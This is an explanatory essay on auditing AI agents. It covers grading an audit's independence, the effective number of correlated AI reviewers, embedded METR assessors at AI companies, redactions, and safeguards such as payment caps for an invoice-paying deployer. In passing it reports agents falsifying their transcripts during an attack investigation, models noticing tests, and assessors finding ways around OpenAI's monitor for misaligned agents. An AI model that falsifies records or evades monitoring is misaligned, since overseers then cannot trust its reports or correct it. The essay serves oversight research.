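The grade for the principal is 0 if the company reviews itself, 1 if a second team under the same managers does the review, and 2 if the company pays a separate organization to do it. Most outside audits of algorithms today get a 2, as does the invoice company's assessor. A 3 requires that someone other than the company appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have access rights it can enforce.

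The substrate includes the model, its alignment training data, tools, guardrails and hosting. An AI reviewer that runs on the agent's own model gets a 0. A check that involves no trained model gets a 3, whether a script does it or a person repeats it by hand. The evidence grades run from 0 for the agent's own account of its work to 3 for records from secure hardware.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. The invoice company's assessor matched payments with a script but sorted the small invoices with a model from the agent's vendor. If the agent runs on that same model, the sorting gets a 0 for substrate, however independent the assessor is in other ways.

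### Why ten AI reviewers can count as two

The assessor might try to improve the sorting by having ten AI reviewers read every small invoice. If they all use the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander adjust for this with the correction that survey statisticians use, which also applies to test invoices copied from a template:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, the result is

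10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8

A hundred reviewers would count as 1.98, and no number of them would count as more than two.

The 1.8 describes how much information the reviewers' average opinion contains. The chance that all ten miss the same forgery depends on why they miss it. Suppose 10% of forgeries contain a trick that always fools the shared model, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the rest. One reviewer then misses 28% of forgeries, and ten together miss just over 10%. An eleventh would make no noticeable difference, because almost all the forgeries still missed contain the trick. If two reviewers on unrelated models each missed 28% of forgeries and their mistakes were independent, only 7.8% would get past both.

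But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language-model judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. They also cite an older experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. Even a human check doesn't remove all the correlation, because some cases are hard for everyone. For example, a smudged account number can fool two unrelated models and an accountant.

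### The 5.9% figure

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The audit they model has a real audit team, a second agent and logs that the provider controls. The figure comes from a model and has not been measured in real audits. It depends on the assumptions that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first agent, and that the internal team reports a fault with probability 0.6.

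The 5.9% figure follows almost entirely from two assumptions, that the second agent misses about 90% of what the first one missed and that the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches. Together they give about 6% (10% × 60%). If the second agent missed only 50%, the same rough arithmetic would give 30%. A company should therefore not quote 5.9% as its own auditors' detection rate, and a critic should not quote it as evidence that internal audits are nearly useless.

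In half of the fault classes that the researchers consider, the internal audit finds nothing, whatever the values of the two probabilities. This follows from how they match each kind of fault to the kind of independence needed to find it. For example, if a company falsifies a log before anyone else sees it, ten honest reviewers who read only that log won't find out. Someone could dispute the classification.

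### Testing the lowest-grade rule

Taking the lowest grade prevents high grades from hiding a fatal weakness. Suppose an insurer appoints and pays an assessor who uses no AI, but the only evidence is the agent's own account of its work. The grades are 3, 3 and 0. Their average is a respectable 2, even though the agent could have invented everything the assessor read.

The rule works less well when an audit covers several claims. The invoice assessor's work on the 900 large payments relies on a script and the bank's list, so a weak method for sorting small invoices doesn't affect it. Each claim should have its own three grades, because a single grade of 0 for the whole audit would discard a well-supported finding along with a doubtful one.

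A low grade means that someone could easily have deceived the auditor, but the auditor may still have found a lot. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would get a 0 for some of its evidence because agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, yet the public learned far more from it than it would have from a self-review with the same grade. An honest but careless company may learn a great deal from an assessor who could not have caught a dishonest company.

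The rule can also discourage improvement, because better evidence won't raise the overall grade if an auditor has no alternative to the agent's own model. Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to report all three grades, and readers should look at those before the minimum.

### Assessors inside AI companies

METR's July proposal covered investigations after an incident. By autumn, assessors were working inside AI companies without waiting for an incident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company and need the expertise to recognize how tests can go wrong.

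*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

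An assessment that METR published three weeks later gave Anthropic much more control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, perhaps because the work had begun in August, before the company announced the new terms. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redaction was less of a problem in METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the top that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

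Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for the November project, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

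Even so, the access revealed information that was missing from Anthropic's public documents. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of that report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold.

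OpenAI also gave assessors access for shorter projects. METR's *Updates* page records that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in the autumn trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The critics' objection to OpenAI's control over the Hugging Face investigation matters less for a finding like this one. If an assessor finds a way around a monitoring system, OpenAI's engineers can confirm that it works by trying it, whoever chose the assessor. But if the assessor reports finding nothing, readers need to know how thoroughly the assessor was able to search.

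### Criticism of embedded assessors

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR staff with such ties from auditing Anthropic.

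METR's funding supports its independence. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could continue without Anthropic's goodwill, though it would lose the free tokens. It has also been willing to criticize Anthropic, as it did in its May review of the company's February report.

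Money doesn't resolve concerns about an assessor's social ties, and it only partly resolves concerns about staffing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the October announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Because others can rerun a repeatable test, it reduces the need to trust the six METR employees.

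The objection about authority is the strongest. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR and decline other assessors, whereas large banks, to which it compares itself, can't dismiss the examiners whom regulators place inside them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. METR can't reach a 3 for its principal under Ghanem and Al-Bander's definition without enforceable access rights, even though it covers its own costs. Only a law or a contract that Anthropic can't easily leave would give METR those rights.

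### Weighing secrecy against publication

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect Anthropic's business, but they may also serve safety, since faster competitors would have less time to test their models. Another reason is that assessors can leak secrets. METR reported two security incidents in August, one involving a stolen key for public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an organization that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target.

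Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. Developers could then copy each other's safety methods, and scientists who don't profit from faster progress could join the debate about standards. Readers could also tell good assessors from friendly ones, which is hard when an assessor publishes only a verdict. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, explained its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

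The November assessment supports Cotra's argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts who saw it might reasonably reach a different conclusion. Yet the report influenced people who couldn't check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says it led many to expect advanced AI sooner.

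Redactions don't always make a company look safer. Here they hid much of the evidence for a worrying conclusion, so a reader who doubts that conclusion can't fully check it, just as they couldn't if it were reassuring.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest giving the public a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. An assessor can also state, for each conclusion, whether the published evidence alone would support it. This reveals none of the company's secrets, and it tells readers which conclusions depend on trusting the assessor's judgment.

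The invoice company has fewer secrets to protect, so it can let the assessor publish everything except suppliers' bank details and the exact settings of its fraud checks. The contract should list those two exceptions before the work starts, because a company that can redact anything it calls confidential will be tempted to redact the double payment.

### What an ordinary deployer can offer

The invoice company rents its model, and the vendor is unlikely to open its systems for one customer, so the company can't give an assessor the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic. It can still give the assessor access to everything on its own side, including the harness, the payment software, the authorization server and the staff who use them. It can also let the assessor test the exact deployed version through the same interface the company uses, with invoices the company hasn't seen.

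The company can get some of the remaining evidence through its contract with the vendor. It should ask the vendor to give notice of model changes, share its copies of the agent's calls, keep those copies during any incident investigation, and let the company show the assessor any confidential safety reports. A small customer may not get all of this, and the assessor should then list what the vendor refused.

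Outside reviews of the vendor help only with the questions they cover. METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly concern catastrophic risks, so a favorable one is no evidence that a Claude model would spot a forged invoice. But if a review found that a model often recognizes when it is being tested, the assessor should consider that finding when deciding how much to trust the results of invoice tests.

The company can also reduce how much anyone needs to know about the model by assuming it might fail completely. If the 5,100 small payments average 900 euros, they total about 4.6 million euros a quarter, or roughly 71,000 per working day. The company could cap the agent's unapproved payments at 100,000 euros a day and have someone check them every evening. If the model started paying false invoices from registered suppliers, the company could then lose up to 100,000 euros before the check, which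 is twice the loss its safety case allows.

Lowering the cap to 50,000 euros a day would block normal business. A cap of 50,000 euros per half day, with a second check at noon, would allow ordinary payments and keep the loss within the limit if the checker detects the false invoices. An assessor can test the cap and the checker without the vendor's help.

Customers of the same vendor could go further by hiring an assessor jointly. If a hundred companies each paid 5,000 euros, they would have half a million euros for the assessment, and the vendor would have to answer questions only once. Because the customers would appoint and pay the assessor, the vendor couldn't choose a lenient one. The vendor could still refuse access, unless enough customers made access a condition of renewing their contracts.
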